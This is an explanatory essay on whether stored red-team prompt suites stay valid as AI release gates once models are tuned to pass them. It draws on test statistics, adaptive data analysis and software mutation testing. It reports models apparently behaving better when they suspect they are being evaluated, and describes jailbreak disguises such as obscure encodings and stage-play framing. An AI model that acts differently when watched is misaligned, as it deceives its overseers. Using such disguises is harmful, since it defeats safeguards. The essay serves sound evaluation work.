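# Do fixed red-team test suites stay valid as release gates once AI models are tuned to pass them?

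## What a red-team release gate is, and how a pass can lose its meaning

Red teaming an AI model means attacking it on purpose to find out where it misbehaves. The term comes from military war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy, and it reached AI through computer security, according to notes on an AI testing workshop from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the simplest form, a few people type at a chatbot until it does something its developer has forbidden. That work is slow and hard to repeat, so developers and testing bodies also store adversarial prompts and run them all against each new model. A red-team suite is a stored set of these prompts with a rule for scoring the model's responses. It serves as a release gate when a developer or regulator requires the result to meet a set threshold before the model goes into use.

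A stored suite is cheap to run, applies the same test to every model, and gives managers and officials a number they can act on. But developers see the results and change their models in response, which is largely the purpose of the results. After a few rounds, a pass may reflect work on those prompts more than how the model will fare against an attacker who has never read them.

### From prompts to a pass

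*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a public test suite built by MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks. The suite covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to legal and medical advice given without a disclaimer, and its official set has 1,000 prompts for each. Some prompts imitate a user who bluntly asks for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about AI safety and adds an excuse, such as being a researcher. Each test is one message and one reply. A panel of language models labels each reply as violating or not, and the score is the percentage of violating replies. MLCommons converts the score into one of five grades, and the highest grade requires a score of 0.1% or less. The designers wanted the overall grade to help non-specialists with yes-or-no questions, and the first one they list is "Should I release this system?"

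AILuminate is a static test, as are most safety benchmarks: its authors fix the inputs before they see the model. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% look only for predefined risks. They found that 79% rely mainly or solely on a pass/fail proportion, which gives a mild lapse the same weight as a disastrous one. A suite's coverage is the share of a stated list of failures or attack techniques that it can reveal. Coverage can therefore be excellent even when the list omits most of what attackers will try.

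A smaller, hypothetical suite has 500 prompts, each a harmful request in some disguise. The developer sends each prompt once, and a judge (a person or, more often, another model) marks whether the model complied with the harmful request. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of prompts on which it complied. The gate allows an ASR of at most 1%, so a model can comply with up to five prompts and still pass.

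Even this number depends on choices that a reader may never see. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that ASR, despite its name, counts attack goals and not attacks, because many studies try each harmful request repeatedly and record a success if any attempt works. A request that gets through 1% of the time on one try has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, of getting through at least once in 392 tries. If all 500 prompts behaved like that, the same model would average an ASR of 1% with one try per prompt and 98% with 392.

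The measured ASR also depends on the judge. If α is the true rate of harmful responses, the measured ASR averages (share of harmful responses the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless responses it wrongly flags) × (1 − α). For example, if a model's true rate is 1.5% and the judge catches 60% of harmful responses with no false alarms, the measured ASR averages 0.9%, and the model will more often than not pass a gate it should fail.

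### What a pass should show

Attackers will write their own prompts rather than limit themselves to those 500, so a pass is useful only for inferring, from a sample, how the model handles prompts outside the suite. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the US standards agency's 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, separates "benchmark accuracy", the performance on the items in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the performance across the wider universe of similar items. A release decision depends on generalized accuracy, which needs a different calculation and has greater uncertainty.

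Medicine's standard way to estimate how high a failure rate could be when no failures have been seen is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who reported series of operations without a complication. If an event has a true rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. So if 300 independent trials produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%.

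For the invented suite, no failures in 500 would put the bound at 0.6%. But the gate allows up to five failures, and five in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.1%. A model with a true rate of 2% would pass about one time in fifteen. If the developer wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the gate can allow at most one failure.

These figures assume that the prompts are independent, but they rarely are. Suite authors tend to write a few dozen templates and fill them in many ways, and a model that withstands one version of a template will probably withstand the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the usual correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the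 500 prompts give about as much information as 147 independent ones. The bound after a clean run then rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

A larger suite would fix that, but not the rule's other assumption, that the trials come from the same source as the cases one cares about. Attackers search for the prompts most likely to make the model fail, whereas surgical patients don't search for the operation most likely to go wrong. If a model refuses every harmful request except those in one obscure encoding, and none of the 500 prompts uses that encoding, the ASR is zero. An attacker who finds the encoding will use nothing else and will succeed nearly every time. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on prompts drawn from one distribution places no upper limit on harm under another unless some further assumption links the two. Checking that link would take a large collection of real attack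 traffic, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for AILuminate. They expect an expert to get a substantially higher unsafe rate with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the model behaves.

So a pass relies on the assumption that a model which resists the suite's prompts also tends to resist others. This is at least plausible if the developer has never seen the suite, because the model's refusals must then come from something more general than those prompts. Once the model is tuned to pass the suite, that reason no longer holds, because its refusals may be specific to those prompts.

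### How a suite reaches the model

Tuning against a suite means using its items, near-copies of those items, or its scores to change or select a model. The crudest way is to train on the items. A developer may do this knowingly, or may unknowingly include a public suite in training data collected from the web. This is called contamination, whether the training data contain the test items themselves or close derivatives.

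Derivatives of test prompts are harder to detect than exact copies, because a search for copies will miss paraphrases, translations and new prompts written from an old template. For its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential and offers developers a practice set, but it drew both at random from one pool. A developer who trained on the practice set would therefore be training on prompts similar to the official ones. MLCommons discourages such tuning, threatens to exclude developers who do it, and holds prompts in reserve to rotate in. It also keeps the make-up of its judge secret, because a developer who had the judge could use it to filter outputs and get a perfect score with a model that is not perfectly safe.

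A third route is ordinary good practice, in which engineers read the failures, see what they have in common, and fix it. Suppose the model fails six of the 500 prompts, and four of the six hide the request inside a stage play. The team adds training examples or a filter for stage plays, and the next version passes. The repair may be genuine, but those four prompts can no longer show how the model handles a disguise its developers did not foresee. Attackers and testers already allow for even narrower repairs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested several companies' leading models for the research organisation FAR.AI. They adapted published attacks instead of copying them because they expected providers to have patched widely circulated wordings but left the underlying mechanism usable.

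Selecting a model by its suite score can make a pass less meaningful even if the model was never trained on the suite. Developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training, and often pick the one that scores best. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true failure rate of 1.5%. Each has about a 24% chance of passing the example gate by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be more than 90%. Checkpoints from a single run tend to fail on the same prompts, so the real chance is lower, but picking the best scorer still makes a pass more likely. A held-out set, which the developer keeps out of training and all development decisions, guards against this only as long as nobody uses its scores to choose a checkpoint.

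Finally, the model may recognise the test format. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) hypothesise that a model trained on general knowledge of how benchmarks work might score better without having seen any of the test items. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, known as evaluation awareness, and this may lead it to behave better than it would in use.

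The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that gives models hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others, but awareness did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It is harder to rule out that models recognise tests without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the measured improvement may have come from that awareness.

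### Three explanations for a better score

Suppose last year's model failed 40 of the 500 prompts, an ASR of 8%, and this year's fails three, an ASR of 0.6%. The new model may be safer, refusing harmful requests however people word them. Or it may be fitted to the tests, so that its refusals depend on the wording or framing of those 500 prompts. The test may also have been too easy from the start. If the prompts are blunt requests in plain English, modest refusal training is enough to pass them, and the improvement is real but has little bearing on attacks that take any skill.

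The ASR is 0.6% in each case, so further testing is needed to tell them apart. One check is to write 500 fresh prompts to the same recipe and keep them from the developer. A fitted model's ASR should rise part of the way back to 8%, while a safer model's should stay near 0.6%. The ASR of a model that faced an easy test will also stay low, because the fresh prompts are just as easy, so exposing that case requires harder attacks. Kaur also recommends running the procedure on a model already known to be unsafe. If that model passes too, the suite does not distinguish safe models from unsafe ones, and adding more prompts of the same kind will not help. Real improvements are usually a mixture, and a single repair can make a model a little safer and much better fitted to the suite.

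A model can also look safer than it is for stranger reasons. In a pilot with images, Ghosh and colleagues found open models that looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. A more capable successor may not make the same mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts and found questions such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. If ASR falls on prompts like that, the model has only started refusing innocent questions.

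Once nearly all current models pass a test, it is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, cite a study of 60 widely used AI benchmarks that rated 29 as highly saturated or worse. They add that saturation does not prove a benchmark invalid. This seems right, because models would pass if they had all become safe, but also if every developer had tuned to the same prompts. Developers do retire saturated tests, as OpenAI did with one of its tests for disallowed content.

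### Why a failure outlasts a pass

According to CSET, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Timm and colleagues based their minimum standard for safeguards on this reasoning. Meeting the standard does not guarantee that a model is secure, but failing it shows that the model lacks defences other companies already use. Tuning a model to pass makes a pass even weaker evidence of security.

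If neither model has seen the 500 prompts, a safe model with a true ASR of 0.3% passes more than 99% of the time, while an unsafe one with a true ASR of 3% passes about once in 400 attempts. A pass is therefore about 400 times as likely to come from the safe model. If the unsafe model's developer then tunes it against the suite until it passes 90% of the time, with its behaviour elsewhere unchanged, a pass is only 1.1 times as likely to come from the safe model, which is almost no evidence of safety. A failure is still more than twenty times as likely to come from the unsafe model, because the safe model rarely fails.

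The asymmetry does not always hold, though. Kaur compares two models, one with half the harm rate of the other, on 520 prompts that behave as independent trials. When the worse model's rate is 1%, seeing no failures is stronger evidence than seeing one. A single failure still points towards the better model, because the worse one would be expected to produce about five. One failure is stronger evidence than none only when the worse model's rate is below about 0.13%. A pass can therefore be strong evidence when the harm is common and the developer has not tuned the model against the prompts.

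Failures need checking as well, because the judge may have flagged a harmless reply or the prompt itself may have been harmless. A confirmed failure on an old suite is hard to dismiss, since the developer has had plenty of opportunity to fix it. If earlier versions of the model passed the same prompt, the failure may also mean that a recent change has undone a safeguard. The suite can help a developer find such problems even when its passes have become weak evidence of safety.

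## Statistical theory of reusing one test set

Statisticians call the study of how selecting models by their test scores affects results "adaptive data analysis." "Adaptive" here describes developers who react to test results, not attackers who react to a model. Most of the findings come from image classifiers and machine-learning competitions, so they need some reinterpretation before they apply to safety tests.

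### Fixed models and chosen models

Suppose a developer settles on a model, and someone then draws n prompts at random from a large population of attacks. The measured ASR will be too high on some draws and too low on others, but these errors average out to zero, so the score is unbiased.

Now suppose the developer tests several models and keeps the one with the lowest ASR. A low score can come from a safer model or from a lucky draw of prompts, and picking the lowest score favours both. The chosen model's score is therefore too low on average, even though each score was unbiased before the choice. The strict remedy, given in the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

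If the developer fixes all the candidates before seeing any score, the damage is limited. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. Let k be the number of models, n the number of test items and ε the largest error one will tolerate. The chance that any of the k measured rates is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

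ε = √(ln(2k/δ) / 2n),

which is of order √(log k / n). With 500 prompts and δ at 5%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points for one model, 8.2 for 20 models and 10.3 for 1,000. Extra models cost little because k enters only through its logarithm. These margins have to cover every possible true rate, though, and they are far too wide for rates near zero. A gate at 1% calls for an exact calculation.

### Twenty checkpoints at one gate

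The gate that allows at most five failures on 500 prompts should reject any checkpoint with a true ASR of 2%, which is twice the limit. Such a checkpoint fails ten prompts on average, with a standard deviation of about three, and the binomial probability that it fails five or fewer is 0.065. If 20 such checkpoints are tested and their errors are independent, the probability that the gate rejects all of them is (1 − 0.065)²⁰, or about 0.26. There is therefore about a three in four chance that at least one passes.

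The best of the 20 will have 4.7 failures on average, a measured ASR of 0.9%, but its true ASR is still 2%. It would fail the gate about 14 times in 15 on 500 fresh prompts from the same source.

Correlated errors lower the chance that at least one checkpoint passes. If all 20 checkpoints failed the same prompts, testing 20 would be no different from testing one, and the chance would fall to 6.5%. Real checkpoints lie between full independence and complete overlap. Suppose that 1% of the attack population defeats every checkpoint and that each checkpoint also fails, independently, on another 1%. The chance that at least one passes is then about 37%.

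Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, and saved ten checkpoints from each. After dropping the weakest, they had 1,235 checkpoints, which agreed with each other much more than they would by chance. For a gate, however, a developer can better judge how much luck the selection added from how far the checkpoints' failures overlap. Overall agreement is a poor guide because two independent checkpoints with an ASR of 2% already agree on 96% of prompts, since both refuse nearly everything. In the half-shared case, they agree on 98%.

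### Climbing a leaderboard without learning anything

Developers seldom fix all their candidate models in advance. They look at a score, change something and test again, so each model depends on earlier scores on the same items. The bound above no longer applies, and in the worst case the error grows to order √(k/n), where k now counts successive evaluations on the test set. Going from 10 to 1,000 evaluations multiplies √(log k) by 1.7 but √k by 10.

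Blum and Hardt show how an error of that size can arise in a competition like those on Kaggle, where a public leaderboard ranks entries by their score on hidden labels. Suppose there are n hidden labels, each 0 or 1. The attacker submits k lists of random guesses and keeps those that score at least 50%. On average, the kept lists beat 50% by an amount of order 1/√n. For each item, the attacker then takes the majority vote of these lists. Voting adds up the small advantages while the random errors partly cancel, so the final entry beats 50% by an amount of order √(k/n).

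With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random lists, the final entry's displayed accuracy is about 61% by a normal approximation, even though the attacker has never looked at the data and the entry is right only half the time on new labels. Blum and Hardt ran the attack on 4,000 leaderboard labels and kept another 8,000 as a check. On the usual kind of leaderboard, which publishes every score, the scores became strongly biased, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near one half.

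An honest analyst can do much the same thing by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 variables of pure noise. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50%, because the variables had no relation to the label. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had already used that set to select the variables.

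### Two ways to ration the answers

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, in which the analyst can query the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to the training set and can ask Thresholdout for an average, such as a model's error rate. Thresholdout computes this average on both sets. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold T plus a little random noise, it returns the training figure, and the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out figure with noise added and deducts one unit from a budget B. It stops answering once the budget runs out.

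The noise makes each answer nearly independent of any single held-out item, a property called differential privacy, so the analyst cannot fit a model to the quirks of individual items. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is within a chosen tolerance of the true value. The number of questions can grow exponentially with n, as long as B, the number of times the analyst may be caught overfitting, grows more slowly than n². In the noise experiment, with T at four percentage points, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the variables carried a real signal, the analyst still found a good classifier.

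A second algorithm from the same paper, SparseValidate, is closer to a release gate because it gives one-bit answers, such as whether a model reaches a set accuracy. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible histories of answers, since an analyst can't learn much from the answers when only a few histories are possible. If a developer hears only "fail" until the first "pass" and then stops, the history before each new attempt must be an unbroken run of fails, so the sequence of models might as well have been fixed beforehand. The chance of a false pass in k attempts is then at most k times the chance in one. With 20 models at a true ASR of 2%, a gate that allowed two failures in 500 instead of five would hold that chance to about 5%, however correlated the models are. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses the same kind of counting for AI agents that repeatedly modify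 themselves and reuse one benchmark to decide which changes to keep.

In Blum and Hardt's Ladder, which is simpler still, the organiser records the lowest error rate so far. If a new submission beats it by more than a step η, the organiser publishes the new rate, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old one. An error rate can fall by η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so most submissions reveal almost nothing. For a suitable η, the published record stays within order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, however competitors choose their k submissions. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness.

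However, the Ladder gives an accurate figure only for the best model so far and no score for the others. This seems to be a small drawback for competitors. When Blum and Hardt re-ran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 valid submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had. Under the majority-vote attack, it showed only a small bias.

### Why reuse did less harm than feared

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same public test sets for almost a decade without any of these protections. If the worst case were typical, much of the apparent progress should have been false.

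Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger image benchmark. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. The new CIFAR-10 set had 2,000 images and the new ImageNet set had 10,000. Every model scored lower on the new sets than on the originals, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

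A drop like this could come from chance, from a change in the kind of image, or from years of tuning to the old test. Chance accounts for about one point. The newest models lost the least, although tuning should have hurt them most because their designers had the longest to adapt to the old test. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

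Their design could not fully separate tuning from a change in the images. Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison because Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part, whose scores they see only at the end. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions, most with well over a thousand submissions. In nearly all the contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores rose together. Among the top tenth of entries, which should be the most tuned, some contests showed a gap, typically of about one percentage point or less.

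Roelofs and colleagues traced most of the outliers to test sets that were very small or not split at random. One contest had a public set of 90 items. Another had about 4,000 brain recordings, but they came from only seven people.

Mania and colleagues attribute the small damage to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Similar models get lucky on the same items, so testing many of them gives fewer chances of an extreme score. Under the standard bound, about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images before the risk that any score is off by more than one percentage point exceeds 5%. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

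Other explanations probably contribute. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who react only when a model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) argues from description length that a model cannot contain much information from the test results if a few words are enough to specify it to an expert who has never seen them. Selection still causes some harm in practice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for training settings and found overtuning, meaning overfitting to the scores that guide the search, in about 40% of runs.

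### What carries over to red-team suites

The reassuring evidence applies best to a developer who sees only overall scores, tests fairly similar models and has a large suite. Even then, it mostly concerns rankings, whereas a release gate depends on the score itself. On ImageNet, the models kept their order, but the best model's error rate rose from 17% to 28%. A one-point gap between public and private scores hardly matters in a contest where accuracies are around 55%, but it equals the entire failure rate that a 1% gate allows.

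Suite size is also a problem. A suite of 500 prompts written from a few dozen templates resembles the Kaggle outliers more than ImageNet, because many prompts share a template, much as the 4,000 recordings came from seven people. The formal protections are also too coarse for a suite this small. For n = 500, the n^(−1/3) factor in the Ladder's error bound is about 13 percentage points, even before the logarithm and constants. Thresholdout's four-point threshold, which worked with 10,000 held-out items, is several times wider than the gate.

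Safety suites also tend to report a score for each kind of hazard, as AILuminate does for 12. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) shows that this can remove the Ladder's advantage. With many criteria, a model that is no better overall can set a record under some weighting of them, and each record reveals something about the hidden items. For a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with log k. Once the number of criteria is around log k, the test set needs to grow on the order of √k.

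They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with thousands of random "routers", rules that send each prompt to one of two models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for every router that no earlier entry beat on every task, in 95% of trials the final router ranked first on the reused items but not on held-out ones. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, this happened in 49% of trials. These were deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. Still, the results weaken any argument that safety suites must be robust because ImageNet was.

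The larger difference is that the theory assumes the developer learns about the test only through the results it returns. Kaggle can let competitors download the test items because it hides the labels. A red-team suite has almost no hidden labels, since the right response to nearly every prompt is to refuse. Anyone who has the prompts therefore has the answer key, and √(k/n) is no longer an upper bound. A model trained to refuse those 500 prompts can score zero after a single round, however it responds to other prompts. Reading the failures and writing new training examples from them falls between this case and ordinary selection by score, but these bounds don't determine where.

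A model may be partly fitted to a test suite even if its developer never sees the prompts. For language-model benchmarks in general, *Measuring what Matters* (2025) argues that as a field works to improve on a popular test, it keeps the techniques that suit that test. A new model built with those techniques is not quite independent of the suite, even if its developer has never run it.

Finally, all these guarantees apply to fresh items from the same source as the old ones. Recht and colleagues tried hard to reproduce that source, and the scores still changed by more than ten points. Attackers do not draw from that source at all. An unlimited supply of new prompts written by the old method would eliminate the selection error, but it would not close the gap between the test prompts and what attackers write.

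## Software testing theory: judging whether a suite is good enough

Software testers face the same gap between test inputs and real ones. A program accepts far more inputs than anyone can run, and users will enter some that the testers did not try. Since the 1970s, researchers have therefore studied whether a given test suite would reveal a fault if the program had one. An adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a suite is thorough enough.

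### What a perfect suite would prove

In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) argued that an ideal criterion for test suites must be reliable and valid. A criterion is reliable if a program passes either all the suites that meet it or none of them. It is valid if, whenever the program has a fault, at least one suite that meets the criterion reveals it. When a criterion has both properties, passing one suite that meets it proves that the program has no faults. If there were a fault, some suite would reveal it because the criterion is valid, and the program would then fail every other suite that meets the criterion because it is reliable, including the one it had passed.

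So testing can in principle prove the absence of faults, which CSET says red teaming cannot do. But someone must first show that the criterion is reliable and valid, which usually requires more knowledge of the program's faults than testers have.

For red teaming, a criterion might require at least 40 prompts for each of 12 hazards. Suppose a model's only weakness is to requests in an obscure encoding. The criterion is valid, because some suite that meets it will include such requests and reveal the weakness. But it is not reliable, because a suite of direct English requests also meets it, and the model would pass that suite. Passing one suite that meets the criterion therefore does not show that the model would pass another.

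Elaine Weyuker took a more modest approach in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986), which lists properties that any sensible criterion should have. For example, an empty suite is never adequate, and adding tests to an adequate suite cannot make it inadequate. A less obvious property is that two programs can give the same output for every input and still need different suites. Testers do not know in advance that the programs agree, and they have reason to look for faults in different places because the programs are built differently.

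Suppose one chatbot refuses requests about poisons because of its training, and another because a filter blocks a list of words. They may respond identically to 500 prompts, but misspellings would be a good test of the filter, while role play would be a better test of the training. For the same reason, a suite that was adequate for last year's model may not be adequate for its successor, even if both get the same score.

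### Why coverage is a weak guide

In practice, many programmers settle for code coverage. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes at its decision points. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires a stricter version for the most critical aircraft software. Coverage has some value as a measure because a test cannot reveal a fault in a line it never runs.

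A test can, however, run a faulty line without revealing the fault. Suppose a bank's program should allow a withdrawal if balance ≥ amount, but a programmer has typed balance > amount. A test that withdraws £50 from an account holding £100 runs the faulty line and passes. Only a test that tries to withdraw the full balance reveals the mistake.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 suites from the tests of five large Java programs, recorded each suite's coverage, and seeded faults in the programs to see how many each suite detected. Larger suites had higher coverage and detected more faults. But among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and faults detected was typically low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage were no better at predicting fault detection. Inozemtseva and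 Holmes concluded that coverage is useful for finding untested code but is a poor target for test quality. In a post on the paper, It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), a site that reviews software research, wrote that the number of tests accounts for most of the predictive value.

Not everyone accepts the comparison. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) points out that programmers have one suite and want to know if it is any good; they rarely choose between suites of equal size for one program. Across a large set of open-source projects with one suite each, statement coverage was the best predictor of how many seeded faults a suite would detect. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Holmes, later argued that researchers should not hold size fixed, because programmers who pursue coverage end up writing more tests. These researchers disagree about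 what coverage predicts, but none of them claims that high coverage guarantees good tests.

A red-team suite's list of hazards or attack techniques works much like code coverage. It shows which hazards or techniques the suite doesn't test, but not whether the prompts for the others would reveal a weakness.

### The pesticide paradox

In *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), Boris Beizer wrote that when programmers keep using the same methods to find bugs, each method leaves behind subtler bugs that it cannot find. He called this the pesticide paradox, after insects that survive repeated spraying.

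Suppose a program has 100 faults and its test suite reveals 80 of them. Once the programmers repair those 80, the same suite reveals none of the remaining 20, so the proportion of the program's faults that it can reveal has fallen from 80% to zero. This happens without any cheating, and the program is much better than it was, but passing the suite does not indicate how many faults are left.

Correcting > to ≥ in a program fixes the fault for every account, but training a language model on the prompts it failed may fix its responses only to those prompts. If so, more than 20 faults remain even though the model passes the suite.

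### Seeding faults on purpose

Mutation testing directly measures a suite's ability to detect faults. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), and the procedure has changed little since.

1. Start with a program that passes its whole suite.
2. Make a copy with one small fault, such as > in place of ≥. The altered copy is a mutant.
3. Run the suite on the mutant. If at least one test now fails, the suite has "killed" it. Otherwise the mutant survives.
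4. Repeat with many other small faults.
5. Set aside the equivalent mutants, whose changes make no difference to what the program does. For example, a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is "less than ten" or "not equal to ten".
6. Divide the number of killed mutants by the number of non-equivalent ones. This is the mutation score, as *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) defines it.

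If a tool makes 100 mutants, of which 10 are equivalent, and the suite kills 72, the score is 72/90, or 0.80. The 18 survivors are often more useful than the score. For example, if the mutant with > survives, the suite needs a test that empties an account.

Step 5 is difficult because no general method can decide whether two programs always behave alike. The suite's score will be too low if the tester leaves equivalent mutants in, and perfect if the tester assumes that every surviving mutant is equivalent.

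Real faults are often larger than a mistyped symbol, so the method relies on two hypotheses. The competent-programmer hypothesis is that programmers write nearly correct code, so most real faults are small departures from a correct program. The coupling hypothesis is that tests sensitive enough to detect all simple faults will also detect most complex ones.

Just and colleagues checked this in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), using 357 faults that programmers had made and later fixed in five open-source programs. Suites that killed more mutants (seeded faults) also detected more real faults, even after allowing for code coverage. For 73% of the real faults, a test that revealed the fault also tended to kill mutants that the rest of the suite had missed. But 17% of the real faults had no suitable mutant, even with better rules for making mutants.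 In ordinary software, seeded faults are therefore a good but incomplete substitute for real ones.

### Mutants written with the tests in view

Traditional tools make mutants by fixed rules, such as swapping one arithmetic sign for another. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) notes that these mutants often fail to capture the variety of real faults. Researchers now use language models to write mutants, and some give the model the tests first.

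In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026) compared how well models write bugs with and without seeing the tests. They used 164 short Python exercises, each with about eight basic tests and a far larger extended set. They asked models to add a subtle bug that the basic tests would miss, and counted it as genuine if the extended set caught it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 144 exercises (88%) when it could see the basic tests and on 12% when it could not. A rule-based tool succeeded with 4% of its mutants.

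Kiele and colleagues had one author review the 65 bugs that the extended tests also missed across these exercises and a second collection. Nine were equivalent and seven exploited an ambiguous task description, but the other 49 were real bugs.

The results also show that feedback can quickly replace access to the tests. When Gemini tried to get bugs past a small fixed suite it had not seen, its success rate rose from 12% to 84% if it could retry up to twice and learned which input had caught its last attempt. A developer who reads a model's failures and fixes them gets similar information, though the comparison is imperfect because developers are not normally trying to hide a bug.

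The same ability can strengthen a suite. In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) used one language-model agent to write mutants that evade the current tests and another to write tests that kill them. The resulting suites detected 8.6% more real faults than suites from the best earlier method based on language models. If one model does both jobs, its mutants and tests may share a blind spot. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) therefore uses only rule-based mutants, so that the faults do not depend on any model under test.

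### A failed analogue: neuron coverage

*DeepXplore* (Pei and colleagues, 2017) was the first well-known attempt to bring adequacy criteria to neural networks. It proposed a criterion based on coverage rather than mutation. This criterion, neuron coverage, is the share of a network's neurons (its basic computing units) that at least one test input activates above a set threshold. The analogy with code is loose because a line of code does the same job each time it runs, while a network spreads each behaviour over many neurons, and one neuron may contribute to many behaviours.

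In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues modified existing attack algorithms to favour inputs that activated more neurons. Suites with higher neuron coverage revealed fewer defects, had inputs that looked less natural, and skewed the network's predictions towards particular classes. A developer who targeted neuron coverage would therefore have made the tests worse.

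### Changing the model instead of the prompt

In research on language models, "mutation" often means altering the input to test the model. In *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?*, Guan, Yuan and colleagues (2025) renamed variables and rewrote loops in coding questions without changing the answers, and models' scores fell by up to 40%. Harmful requests can be reworded in the same way, and if a model refuses the original wording but complies with a synonymous one, its refusal was too narrow.

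The developer tests the suite by putting a known defect into the model or its safeguards while keeping the prompts the same. The developer might fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to comply with requests in one encoding, switch off the output filter for one language, or delete a rule from the model's standing instructions. If the altered model still passes, the suite misses that defect. Kaur's check with a model already known to be unsafe is the simplest case, and mutation testing extends it to many models with different weaknesses. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes such changes to an agent's prompt, tools, underlying model and context. According to the paper, a good suite's results should change if an instruction is removed but not if a word is replaced with a synonym.

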